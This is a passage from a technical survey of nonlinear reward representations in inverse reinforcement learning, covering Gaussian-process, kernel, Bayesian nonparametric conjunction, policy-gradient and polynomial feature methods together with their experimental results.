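An IRL algorithm doesn't observe rewards, so GPIRL has to infer the values u as well as the kernel. It stores a reward only at selected reference states, which Levine and colleagues call inducing points. It then searches for the rewards u and the kernel parameters θ that maximise

log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ | Xᵤ),

where D is the set of demonstrations, Xᵤ holds the feature values of the inducing points, and r is the posterior mean.

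The first term is the maximum entropy log-likelihood. To evaluate it, the algorithm computes the reward of every state from u, solves for Q and V under that reward, and adds up Q − V over the demonstrated steps. The values u leave some uncertainty about the reward at other states, and strictly the likelihood should average over the possible rewards. Because this average has no closed form, Levine and colleagues used only the mean reward given u. They reasoned that a learner would also use the mean to predict rewards in a new environment.

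The second term is the Gaussian-process prior:

log P(u, θ | Xᵤ) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(θ) + constant.

The first part of the prior penalises rewards that disagree with the kernel, such as very different values at two states with high covariance. The second part favours simple kernels, under which many states vary together. Two inducing points that differ in only one feature show how these parts set the relevance weights. With β = 1, a large relevance weight for that feature might give the points a covariance of 0.14, and a weight near zero might give them a covariance of 0.99. The table gives the sum of the first two parts of the prior.

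| Rewards at the two points | Covariance 0.14 | Covariance 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.87 | 1.46 |
| 1 and −1 | −1.15 | −98.04 |

The objective improves as the relevance weight shrinks if equal rewards explain the demonstrations, but a small weight incurs an extremely large penalty if explaining them requires opposite rewards. The likelihood term pulls the rewards u towards values that explain the expert's actions, so GPIRL can learn that a feature is irrelevant without direct evidence about rewards.

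Left alone, the prior has a degenerate solution. As β or all of the relevance weights approach zero, −½ log|K| grows without limit, and the other terms stay finite if u shrinks to zero at the same time. Levine and colleagues blocked this in two ways. They treated the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, so that no two are exactly redundant while at least one feature is relevant. They also chose the prior on the kernel parameters as

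log P(θ) = −½ tr(K⁻²) − Σₘ log(λₘ + 1).

The trace term penalises kernels under which the reward at one point almost determines the reward at another. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which favours rewards that depend on few features, and MMPBoost had no comparable penalty. For example, a single relevance weight of 4 gives a penalty of log 5, or about 1.61, while weights of 2 on each of two features give 2 log 3, or about 2.20.

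Each step of the optimisation constructs and inverts K, and the inversion time grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. If all 1,024 cells of a 32-by-32 grid were inducing points, the inversion would take about 512 times as long as with 128 of them. Levine and colleagues used the states on the demonstrated paths as inducing points and added random states up to a chosen number. Two well-placed points could represent a reward with two constant regions, but nobody knows the right places in advance, so the points have to cover the feature space reasonably well.

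### A kernel for rewards with steps

The basic kernel suits rewards that change smoothly with the features, but Objectworld's reward jumps when the distance to an object crosses a threshold and is flat on either side. With a relevance weight of 4 on distance, the covariance between 2.5 and 3.5 cells is 0.14, low enough to allow a jump between them. However, the covariance between 3.5 and 30 cells is practically zero, so evidence about the reward at one of these distances doesn't help predict it at the other, even though both lie on the same flat stretch.

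Levine and colleagues dealt with this by warping each feature before it enters the kernel:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)).

The centre m sets the location of the step, and the scale ℓ sets its width. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.1, the warped values of 2.5, 3.5 and 30 cells are about 0.007, 0.993 and 1. The covariance between 2.5 and 3.5 cells is still 0.14, but between 3.5 and 30 cells it is now nearly 1. The reward can therefore change sharply at the threshold and stay level elsewhere. It can also vary nonlinearly within the sensitive region, so the warping is more flexible than fitting a single sigmoid to the reward. GPIRL learns m and ℓ together with everything else, so the designer doesn't have to list thresholds in advance, as in FIRL.

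The objective generally has several local optima once the kernel parameters are free, and warping makes this problem worse. As ℓ becomes small, the gradient with respect to the centre m falls to zero, so the search stops in the wrong place if m hasn't reached the right threshold by then. Levine and colleagues repeated the optimisation from a few random starting points, which they found necessary for consistently good results with the warped kernel.

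### Training scores and transfer scores

The main objectworld experiments used two colours and between 4 and 128 demonstrated paths, each 8 steps long. A second set used 32 paths and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. Twelve colours give 24 distances, or 768 yes-or-no indicators. Levine and colleagues repeated every test, including the transfer to new grids, with eight random environments. They sampled the demonstrations from the maximum entropy model's stochastic policy, so the expert sometimes chose poor actions.

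With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, even as the number of distractor colours increased. Maximum entropy IRL and FIRL improved with more paths but still performed worse than GPIRL. With continuous distances instead of indicators, GPIRL with the warped kernel was about as accurate, while maximum entropy IRL did worse. The supplement also compared older margin-based methods, including LEARCH, which was missing from the FIRL experiments. None of them matched the three main methods.

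The comparison with maximum entropy IRL is the most informative because both methods use the same model of the expert's behaviour and differ in how they represent the reward. Levine and colleagues also tried maximum entropy IRL with a sparsity-inducing prior on its weights. This helped, but a gap remained, which suggests that selecting features was not enough and that the reward's nonlinearity also mattered. The gap to FIRL is harder to interpret because FIRL assumes an optimal expert. Given the indicators, it can represent the objectworld reward exactly, but on these noisy paths it learned an overly complex reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

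In the highway tests, the expert drove as fast as possible on a three-lane road but avoided exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. Each vehicle was a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features gave the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind in each lane, ahead and behind. The synthetic demonstrations were 32 steps long. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL's advantage over the linear methods was hardly large enough on the training road to justify its extra computation, but it was much larger on new roads. This is probably because a linear method can combine many indicators to mark the particular stretches of one road where the expert slowed down. On another road, the same indicators coincide with different vehicles. With continuous features, the linear methods struggled even on the training road.

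People then drove the simulated car while trying to follow the police rule, which gave the experimenters human demonstrations with a known intended reward. Given 2 to 16 of these demonstrations, GPIRL again recovered the rule more accurately than the other methods. Its scores were similar for human and synthetic drivers, so the maximum entropy model seems to describe people's mistakes on this task reasonably well. The result is less certain to hold for people pursuing their own preferences, because the experimenters chose a rule that depended on the supplied features.

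Levine and colleagues acknowledged that they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expected maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when the designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the reward.

### The same task with good and poor features

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) extended the Gaussian-process reward to continuous states and actions, where computing values for every state is impractical. The method examines the reward only near the demonstrated path. It favours rewards under which the path lies at a sharp local peak, so that small changes to the actions would lower the total reward. The expert therefore doesn't have to find the best path overall. For example, a driver who takes every corner well but chooses a slow route still provides useful evidence. The experiments included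 a robot-arm task.

In the experiment, the reward depended on the position of the tip of a two-link arm, with a Gaussian peak in the middle, four pits around it, and a penalty on large actions. As position features, Levine and Koltun gave the algorithms either a grid of 25 Gaussian bumps, whose weighted sums can reproduce the reward, or just the tip's two coordinates. Only the Gaussian-process variant learned the reward from the coordinates. In a separate navigation task with good linear features, the linear variant needed fewer examples.

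This is better evidence about missing features than the objectworld results, because the task stayed the same and only the features changed. The case still favours the kernel, because it had only two coordinates to combine and the true reward consisted of Gaussian bumps, the same shape as the features the kernel creates.

The same method learned three driving styles from people, with sixteen 13-second examples of each. The features were speed, deviation from the lane centres, and bump-shaped functions at the front, back and sides of the other cars. There was no true reward, so Levine and Koltun compared the learned driving with held-out demonstrations. For the aggressive style, the learned driving averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour and the demonstrations 158.2. The tailgating style matched less well. The learned driving averaged 97.5 kilometres per hour against the person's 115.3, and it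 spent no time just in front of another car, where the person spent 7 seconds. Levine and Koltun concluded that the nonlinear variant still relies on features to generalise to unseen states, and that complex tasks would need better ways of constructing them.

### Comparisons between actions

Qiao and Beling based their Gaussian-process reward on work in preference learning. Chu and Ghahramani had modelled a person's choices among labels with an unobserved function drawn from a Gaussian process. The higher the function's value for one option relative to another, the more likely the person is to prefer that option. These comparisons depend directly on the function's values, so learning from them requires no planning. Demonstrated actions are less direct evidence of the reward, because an expert may step onto a low-reward cell that leads to higher reward later.

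Qiao and Beling therefore compared actions by their long-term values. At each observed state, they drew a small graph in which every action the expert took ranks above every action the expert did not take. The probability of a preference for action a over action b is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the comparisons. If the expert took several different actions in the same state, another term draws their Q-values together. Each action has its own Gaussian process for the reward of taking it in a given state.

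With the kernel parameters fixed, finding the most probable rewards is a convex problem, so every local optimum is global. The convexity depends on computing Q from the observed policy's transitions, which makes Q linear in the rewards. Choosing the kernel parameters is a separate step. Qiao and Beling's kernel has only one width per action and no relevance weight for each feature, so it cannot discount irrelevant features as GPIRL does.

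On small grids, they measured the fraction of 1,000 new problems in which the learner reached the teacher's goal. Their method did better than a linear one, especially with few observations, and its accuracy varied less. The second task was to get an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. The learner saw the expert's behaviour in only half of the discretised states, but the predicted reward produced driving about as good as the true reward did. Reaching a known kind of goal is an easier test than recovering a conditional rule like the police rule, and neither task withheld a relevant feature.

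### Similar features, opposite rewards

Every kernel so far assumes that states with similar relevant features have similar rewards. A test called binaryworld violates that assumption. Each cell of a grid holds a red or a blue dot, and its features are the colours of the nine dots in the 3-by-3 block around it. The reward is 1 if exactly four are blue, −1 if exactly five are blue, and 0 otherwise.

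Changing one dot from red to blue can thus turn a reward of 1 into −1. Two blocks with four blue dots each can have the same reward but differ in eight of the nine features, if none of their blue dots are in the same place. With β and all relevance weights equal to 1, the blocks with opposite rewards have a covariance of 0.61, while the blocks with equal rewards have a covariance of 0.02. Relevance weights can't correct this, because the useful feature is the number of blue dots. All nine dots matter equally to that number, and no choice of weights on the individual dots makes the kernel depend on it alone.

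*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) added a layer to the model. One set of Gaussian processes maps the supplied features to several latent features, with some noise, and another Gaussian process maps the latent features to the reward. The reward kernel measures similarity between latent features, so blocks with four blue dots can share a reward if the lower layer maps them all to nearby points.

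Fitting both layers is harder than fitting GPIRL because the latent features are also uncertain and affect the reward through an inverted covariance matrix. Jin and colleagues maximised a lower bound on the log-probability of the demonstrations. The bound includes the maximum entropy likelihood, a prior on the reward values, and a penalty on latent features that differ from their prior without helping to explain the demonstrations. To keep the likelihood tractable, they computed it from single best values for the reward and the latent features, much as GPIRL uses only the posterior mean. With K inducing points in each layer and n states, computation time grows as nK² instead of n³.

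On binaryworld, GPIRL and the two-layer model both performed satisfactorily on the training grid, but the two-layer model was significantly better on new grids. In a plot of its latent features, states with different rewards formed separate clusters, although the same states were thoroughly mixed in the original feature space. The two-layer model also scored better than GPIRL on the highway task and, in both training and transfer, on a version of objectworld.

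The latent features are more fully constructed than GPIRL's bumps because they place close together states that the original features keep apart. The transfer results suggest that this similarity carries over to new layouts. But the latent features need not be interpretable, and no axis has to equal the number of blue dots if another arrangement of the clusters explains the behaviour equally well. The model also starts from the same nine colours as GPIRL. Without the colour of the centre dot, a block with four visible blue dots could have a reward of 1 or −1, and adding layers could not separate the two cases.

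### Gaussian processes over values, and kernels in games

GPIRL has to solve the planning problem again whenever it changes the reward. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, avoided this by modelling the sum f(s) = r(s) + γV*(s), where V* is the optimal value. Once f is available, the reward follows from one subtraction:

r(s) = f(s) − γ maxₐ Σ T(s′|s,a) f(s′).

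One version of their method modeled f as a Gaussian process with relevance weights. They tested it on a 5-by-5 objectworld with two objects and measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

This saves much computation, but it changes what the relevance weights mean. A feature the expert doesn't care about can be relevant to f because it predicts future reward. For instance, the distance to a doorway matters for f if the goal is in the next room. Levine and Koltun had objected to an earlier method that learned values directly, arguing that good features for a value function are hard to construct and don't carry over to other environments. The same objection applies to reading a person's preferences from the relevance weights of f.

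*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) also models values. It places a Gaussian process on the optimal Q-values and derives the distribution of the reward from them. A neural network converts each state and action into a vector, and the kernel compares these vectors instead of supplied features, so the method can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. From 20 demonstrations of Pong, it averaged a score of 19.7, close to the 20.0 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. In Space Invaders it scored 701 and IQ-Learn scored 740. These scores all come from the game in which the learner trained, so they don't show whether the learned reward would transfer.

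The main gain is better estimates of uncertainty. GPIRL used only the mean of its Gaussian process, although Levine and colleagues suggested that a learner could avoid states where the reward is uncertain or ask for demonstrations there. Bajgar and colleagues tried both ideas. On 100 random 8-by-8 grids, their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90.1 per cent of states, against 52.1 per cent for an earlier scalable method. In a simulated lunar lander, the learner did substantially better when it chose where an expert should demonstrate than when the choices were random. Caution helped less. On the grids, a policy designed for the worst tenth of plausible rewards scored 49.7 in those cases, against 49.0 for the ordinary policy, a difference well within the margin of error. Its return under the true reward was lower, at 66.9 against 70.8, on a scale where the optimal policy scores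 100.

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) uses a kernel without a Gaussian process to learn rewards in large populations, where each agent's reward depends on its state, its action and the distribution of the other agents. The paper assumes that the reward belongs to the function space that the kernel generates, which makes the reward linear in the kernel's features. The learner can therefore match the expert's feature expectations much as Abbeel and Ng did, but in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

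They tested the method on a traffic game in which drivers' preferences reverse depending on the state. The kernel method's error in recovering the drivers' policy was less than a tenth of the error of a linear reward with a similar number of parameters. Their analysis assumes the expert's feature expectations are known exactly and leaves the effect of limited data to future work. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same kind of reward when the objective is a long-run average, and describes assuming that the reward lies in the kernel's function space as the counterpart of assuming a linear reward. A kernel greatly enlarges the span of the features, but the guarantee still requires the true reward to lie within that span.

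### What a kernel recovers

A kernel works well when the reward is an unknown nonlinear function of features the designer has already supplied. The objectworld and robot-arm results support this for cases with a few relevant inputs. The binaryworld results show that a second layer can help when similarity in the original features is misleading.

Whatever the kernel, the learned reward can depend only on the features supplied. If the coffee robot's features are only the cup's height and tilt, the reward can't depend on whether the cup is above the laptop. The uncertainty estimate doesn't reveal the missing feature either, because the variance depends on how far a state's features are from those of the inducing points. If the demonstrations cover a given height and tilt well, the variance there will be low whether or not the cup is above the laptop.

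A Gaussian process given the raw coordinates of the cup and the laptop can represent the preference, but it may need many demonstrations to learn it. Moving both objects one unit in the same direction doesn't change the distance between them. Yet with β and the relevance weights equal to 1, the covariance between the two states is only e⁻¹, or about 0.37, because two coordinates have changed. The learner has to learn from examples that only the difference between the objects' positions matters. If the laptop stays in one place throughout the demonstrations, they give no evidence that its coordinates matter, and the sparsity penalty pushes the relevance weights on those coordinates towards zero. The learned reward would then keep the cup away from the laptop's original position, even after someone moved the laptop.

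The relevance weights are best seen as feature selection. They can reveal that a driver's reward depends on speed and on the distance to police vehicles, which is useful when there are hundreds of distractors, but they don't show how the two interact. The kernel depends only on differences between feature values, so swapping "B" for "not B" leaves every covariance unchanged. A reward of 1 for "A and B" therefore has the same prior probability as a reward of 1 for "A without B" under any relevance weights, although the two describe opposite attitudes to B. The composite feature exists only implicitly, in the rewards at the inducing points. Finding out whether the driver slows down or speeds up near the police requires evaluating the learned reward there at low and high speeds. Choi and Kim, who later compared their own method with GPIRL, went back to writing the conjunctions explicitly.

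## Explicit features inferred from demonstrations, from 2013

Choi and Kim wanted to combine FIRL's readable conjunctions with GPIRL's tolerance for an expert's mistakes. Their algorithm, BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric feature construction for IRL), treats the list of composite features, including its length, as unknown and searches for the lists most probable given the demonstrations. The designer still has to supply the atomic features. Later methods relaxed that requirement, first by deriving features from the expert's policy and then by generating polynomials of the raw state.

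### A prior over lists of formulas

BNP-FIRL keeps the weighted sum r = w₁φ₁ + … + w_Kφ_K, but each φₖ is a conjunction of atomic features or their negations. Three sets of binary variables define these conjunctions. Zₘₖ = 1 includes atomic feature m in composite feature k, and Uₘₖ determines whether it appears as is (1) or negated (0). Setting xₘ = 0 removes atomic feature m from every composite feature. For example, "A and not B" has Z = 1 for both A and B, with U = 1 for A and U = 0 for B.

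Because the weights of the conjunctions are added together, they can also express an "or". Suppose a driver dislikes driving at speed 3 when a police car or a police motorcycle is within a distance of 2. This penalty can be written as a weight of −5 on "speed 3" and a weight of 5 on "speed 3, no police car within 2 and no police motorcycle within 2". At speed 3, the weights cancel if neither vehicle is within 2, and otherwise only the −5 applies.

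M atomic features allow up to 3ᴹ conjunctions, because each atomic feature can be plain, negated or absent. Choi and Kim therefore needed a prior that favours short lists of these composite features without fixing their length, and they used the Indian buffet process. In the buffet analogy, atomic features are diners and composite features are the endlessly many dishes they choose from. The first atomic feature joins a random number of composites with average α. The m-th joins each existing composite with probability n/m, where n is the number of atomic features already in it, and then starts a random number of new composites with average α/m.

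The expected number of composites is therefore α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), or about 5.4 when α = 1 and M = 128, the number of atomic features in a four-colour objectworld. But each atomic feature joins α composites on average, so the typical formula would contain about 24 conditions and would hardly ever be true. The master switches correct this because their prior favours switching most atomic features off. If only one in twenty stays on, the average formula has about 1.2 conditions.

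### Sampling the features and their weights

To connect a reward with the demonstrations, BNP-FIRL uses the Boltzmann model of an imperfect expert:

P(a|s) = exp(ηQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ\*(s,b)).

Q\*(s,a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and η expresses confidence in the expert. If the Q\* values of two actions differ by 1, the expert picks the better action with probability 0.73 when η = 1 and 0.99 when η = 5. A wrong turn therefore makes the true reward less probable, whereas in FIRL it would rule that reward out.

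Nobody can score every possible list of formulas, so BNP-FIRL draws samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This technique makes small random changes to a current guess and accepts them in such a way that, in the long run, each guess turns up as often as its probability warrants. One round goes through these changes:

1. Switch each atomic feature on or off, weighing the likelihood of the demonstrations against the prior for few active features.
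2. Choose between the plain and the negated form of each atomic feature in each composite. The prior is neutral here, so only the likelihood counts.
3. Add each atomic feature to the existing composites, or remove it from them.
4. Now and then, propose a new composite that contains a single atomic feature and has a random weight, and accept it with probability min(1, ρ), where ρ is the ratio of the new likelihood to the old.
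5. Shift each weight by a small random amount, and accept or reject the shift on the likelihood and the prior for weights.

Any change that alters the reward also alters Q\*, so the algorithm has to solve the planning problem again to evaluate each such change. This restricts BNP-FIRL to problems small enough to solve thousands of times.

The prior in the third step discourages adding distractors. When a composite contains one of 128 atomic features, the prior odds against adding a particular second one are 127 to 1. However, a small improvement in fit can outweigh these odds. Fifty demonstrations of 20 steps contain 1,000 actions, so a distractor that raises the average probability of each action by half a per cent multiplies the likelihood by almost 150.

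Choi and Kim scored the average reward over all the samples, because the average minimises the expected squared error. To display formulas, they used the single most probable sample, since lists of different lengths cannot be averaged. The readable reward is therefore not quite the one that performs best, though the difference was small on the taxi data below.

### Four formulas where FIRL had 21

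On a 32-by-32 objectworld, the most probable sample contained four composite features, while FIRL needed 21. As before, A stands for "closer than 3 to colour 1" and B for "closer than 2 to colour 2". D stands for "closer than 9 to colour 3", which has no effect on the true reward.

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B | 8.61 |
| A and not B | −11.53 |
| A and not B and D | −7.29 |
| not D | 0.51 |

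The first two formulas are the true rule. The other two also include the distractor colour, and adding up the weights shows how it affects the reward.

| Cell | True reward | Learned reward where D holds | Learned reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| A without B | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Not A | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The learned reward has a different scale from the true one, which doesn't matter, and it puts the three cases in the right order in both columns, but its proportions are off. In the true reward, the penalty for a bad cell is twice the size of the reward for a good one. The learned ratio is about 2.2 near colour 3 and 1.3 away from it, so an agent far from colour 3 would be too willing to cross a stretch of A alone to reach a good cell. Someone reading the list could notice colour 3, ask whether it belongs there, and delete both formulas.

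With optimal demonstrations, BNP-FIRL had a lower expected value difference than FIRL and matched GPIRL. It beat both when the expert chose at random a fifth of the time. Choi and Kim attributed the advantage over FIRL mainly to the weighted sum, which lets several composite features hold in the same state. They conjectured that BNP-FIRL's likelihood handles noise particularly well, but they did not isolate the cause. BNP-FIRL also averages over many plausible rewards, whereas GPIRL uses a single best estimate, and averaging alone could reduce the effect of random mistakes.

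The simulated highway test used 31 atomic features and an expert who again slowed down near the police. BNP-FIRL also did better than FIRL and slightly worse than GPIRL here, and the rewards from both BNP-FIRL and GPIRL looked very similar to the true one. Writing the formulas out therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests.

However, the true rules in both worlds are short conjunctions. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) found that BNP-FIRL performed poorly on binaryworld, where the reward depends on how many of nine dots are blue. They put the number of conjunctions needed at 512, one for each pattern of dots. Patterns with zero reward need no conjunction, but that still leaves 126 patterns with four blue dots and 126 with five.

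The sampler also gets almost no guidance towards those formulas, because it adds one condition at a time. If red and blue are equally likely, a cell's expected reward is −0.05 when a given dot is blue and 0.05 when it is red. The signal reaches its full size of 1 or −1 only when a formula specifies all nine dots. Adding the atomic feature "exactly four blue" would have made half of the rule trivial. Conjunctions can also represent only rewards that are flat between thresholds, as Wulfmeier and colleagues noted, so many formulas are needed to approximate a preference that grows smoothly with distance.

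Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up some readability for flexibility. They fed the rewards from BNP-FIRL's successive samples into a neural network and evolved the network's structure until its policy matched the demonstrated actions. The final reward is the network's output, and the formulas only supply its inputs. They reported better performance than with the plain average, but longer running times.

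### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Choi and Kim also tested BNP-FIRL on GPS traces of real taxi journeys. They matched 500 trips by 10 taxis, totalling 1,137 miles, to a map of 20,531 road segments. Each trip has its own destination, which has zero reward, and every segment on the way has a negative reward, so the driver is modelled as seeking the route with the smallest total penalty. The weights are the same for all trips. The 18 atomic features describe the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it is one-way, and the angle of the turn.

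The table shows how well each method predicted held-out trips. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of the distance on the correct segments.

| Method | Turns | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights from simple feature counts | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| MAP Bayesian IRL | 84.97% | 46.87% |
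| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| BNP-FIRL, average of samples | 86.28% | 48.70% |

MAP Bayesian IRL is the most useful comparison because it looks for the single most probable reward under the same Boltzmann model but has only the atomic features. The composite features improve turn prediction by 1.3 percentage points and route prediction by 1.8. If the reported standard errors are independent, these gains are about 2.2 and 1.6 times their standard errors, so the evidence is reasonably strong for the first and weaker for the second. The larger gap to maximum entropy IRL is little evidence that the features helped, because that method also did worse than a heuristic that only counted how often the drivers used each kind of road. Choi and Kim didn't run FIRL or GPIRL on this task, since neither adapts easily to many destinations with shared weights, so the results can't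 be used to rank BNP-FIRL against the other methods that go beyond a weighted sum of the supplied features.

Only three of the nine learned formulas combine several atomic features, which fits the modest gain. The list is easy to use. For example, going straight along a two-way, two-lane primary street with a limit of 20–30 mph lowers the reward by 0.64 per segment, and a hard left turn lowers it by a further 2.64, about as much as four more such segments. One formula penalises every highway turn except a soft right, which Choi and Kim read as an exception for exit ramps. It also requires that the highway not be a secondary street. This is true of every highway, so the condition never affects the reward, and the likelihood does not favour removing it.

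Good predictions don't establish that drivers care about these features. None of the features describes traffic, and a driver who hates waiting for oncoming cars would also avoid hard left turns. That driver would differ from one who dislikes the turn itself at junctions where a traffic light protects the left turn, but the data don't show which junctions have such lights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such omissions as inevitable in real demonstrations. Choi and Kim attributed the highway penalty to the shortness of the trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. If they are right, the penalty reflects the sample of trips rather than a dislike of highways, and it would give misleading predictions for a drive across the region.

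*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) objects that BNP-FIRL assumes the features are known, and so selects features instead of learning them. The objection is fair in that BNP-FIRL, like FIRL, cannot supply a missing measurement. But BNP-FIRL does more than select features, because its conjunctions extend the feature span.

### Features from the expert's policy

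A different approach needs no atomic features. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a fact about optimal behaviour. If a policy with parameters θ is the best of its kind, small changes to θ cannot improve its expected return J, so the gradient of J is zero:

∇J(θ) = Σ d(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a) = 0,

where the sum runs over states and actions and d(s,a) counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Fitting a policy to the demonstrations supplies π and ∇log π, and counting visits supplies d. The equation is then a set of linear constraints on the unknown Q, one for each policy parameter. Standard linear algebra gives a list of functions whose weighted sums are exactly the solutions, and these functions are the new features.

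A second step converts the features from long-term values into rewards by subtracting, in each state, the average value over the policy's actions. The results measure how much better or worse each action is than the expert's usual behaviour, and the step needs no model of the environment.

The gradient is also zero at a minimum, so a third step checks the curvature. In a one-step task where the expert's action a is Ks plus random noise, for a state s and a fixed number K, the rewards −(a − Ks)², (a − Ks)² and a constant all satisfy the gradient condition. The expert's K maximizes expected reward under the first and minimizes it under the second, while every policy is equally good under the third. Metelli and colleagues keep the features for which the expert is at a maximum and reverse the sign of those for which it is at a minimum. They then weight the features to make the maximum as sharp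 as possible, by a simple measure of total curvature. In the example, this selects the first reward.

The reward −(a − Ks)² is also a reward for acting like the expert, and it doesn't show whether the expert was trying to stay in a lane or save fuel. The choice of policy model matters as much here as the feature list does in other methods. Metelli and colleagues showed that a policy with more parameters leaves fewer compatible rewards. The features carry information only because the policy model is too simple to represent every possible policy. If it had a free parameter for every action probability, and none of those probabilities were zero, all actions in a state would need to have the same Q, and the second step would then reduce every feature to zero.

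The experiments measured how quickly a new agent learned from the recovered reward. In Taxi, a simulated pick-up-and-deliver task unrelated to the San Francisco data, an agent learned faster from a reward recovered from 100 demonstrations than from the true reward. The same happened with 20 demonstrations in a linear control task and in a task where a car has to climb a hill, even though the car's driver acted at random a tenth of the time. Metelli and colleagues called the result unexpected. A reward that penalises each departure from expert behaviour gives feedback at every step, whereas the true reward may come only at the end, so fast learning is poor evidence that the recovered reward captures the expert's goal. The method recovers rewards only for the states and actions in the demonstrations, and in continuous problems it estimates the rest from nearby examples.

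Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, later made compatibility a matter of degree. A reward is more compatible when the expert's return under it is closer to the best possible return. The all-zero reward is still perfectly compatible, so choosing a single reward requires another criterion, such as the curvature criterion above.

### Polynomials of the raw state

The two methods from 2024 generate candidate features from the recorded state variables. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses every state variable, every square and every product of two variables as candidates. A state with d variables gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates, or 14 for the four variables of a cart that balances a pole. A learner that matches the expert's averages on all of them also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states.

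Baimukashev and colleagues chose among the candidates using the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability equals its reward minus a constant. A feature that matters to the reward should therefore vary with the log-probability. Their method estimates how common each state is in the demonstrations, adds up the logarithms of these estimates along each trajectory, and uses the total as a stand-in for the unknown reward. It then tests each candidate separately, keeps those that best predict the total, and fits their weights by maximum entropy IRL.

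Later in 2024, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* extended this method to simulated robots with 11 to 27 state variables. It added products of three variables to the candidate features, bringing the total to 1,139 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 variables. It also estimated the probability of each transition between states, whereas the earlier version treated successive states as independent.

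The table gives the average true reward each learned policy collected. AIRL is an adversarial method whose reward is a neural network. The final column is for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | State variables only | All candidates | Hand-picked | AIRL | Selected | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −467.8 | −220.8 | −214.1 | – | −216.8 | −157.0 |
| CartPole | 8.4 | 114.7 | 92.9 | – | 454.9 | 500.0 |
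| Acrobot | −500.0 | −132.3 | −500.0 | – | −134.6 | −73.5 |
| Hopper | 1,222 | – | 975 | 1,289 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | – | 1,233 | 1,856 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | – | 4,991 | 5,264 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,681 | – | 1,095 | −1,189 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

The nonlinear candidate features clearly help, since the state variables alone fail completely on CartPole and Acrobot. Selecting among the candidates shows a large benefit only on CartPole, while keeping all of them worked just as well on Pendulum and Acrobot. On the robots, the selected features reached 73 to 81 per cent of the true-reward score on three tasks and exceeded it on Ant, though by much less than the spread between runs. They used 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for the adversarial network by the paper's count. All the demonstrations came from trained agents, so the results don't show how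 well the selection works on inconsistent human demonstrations.

The selection rule can miss a preference that the expert satisfies perfectly every time, because the corresponding feature then has the same total in every demonstration and cannot correlate with anything. For example, if someone always carries the coffee upright, the rule would have no basis for keeping tilt. The later paper mixes in trajectories from a barely trained agent and labels them as improbable, which adds some variation in the feature if that agent spills the coffee.

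A state can also be common for reasons other than reward, such as gravity, and its features can then score well even if the expert is indifferent to them.

### Reading the learned reward

The reward for HalfCheetah has 12 terms, six of which multiply s₈, the forward velocity:

(1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁) s₈.

The paper describes this as a reward for running forward, which is broadly right. The learned and true rewards had a correlation of 0.78 over 150 trajectories. Doubling the weight on s₈ raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09, although the three ranges of speeds overlap. The products make the formula harder to interpret than it looks. Unlike a logical conjunction, which is either true or false, a polynomial term can reverse its meaning depending on the value of another variable. For example, when s₀ and s₁₆ are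 zero, the formula penalises moving forward if s₁₁ is below about −2.8.

HalfCheetah is also a small test of missing information, because the true reward depends on distance travelled and the force applied at the joints, and the recorded state contains neither. Velocity is an excellent substitute for distance. The learner had only joint angles and speeds to substitute for force, and the paper interprets some negative terms as a partial substitute for the force penalty.

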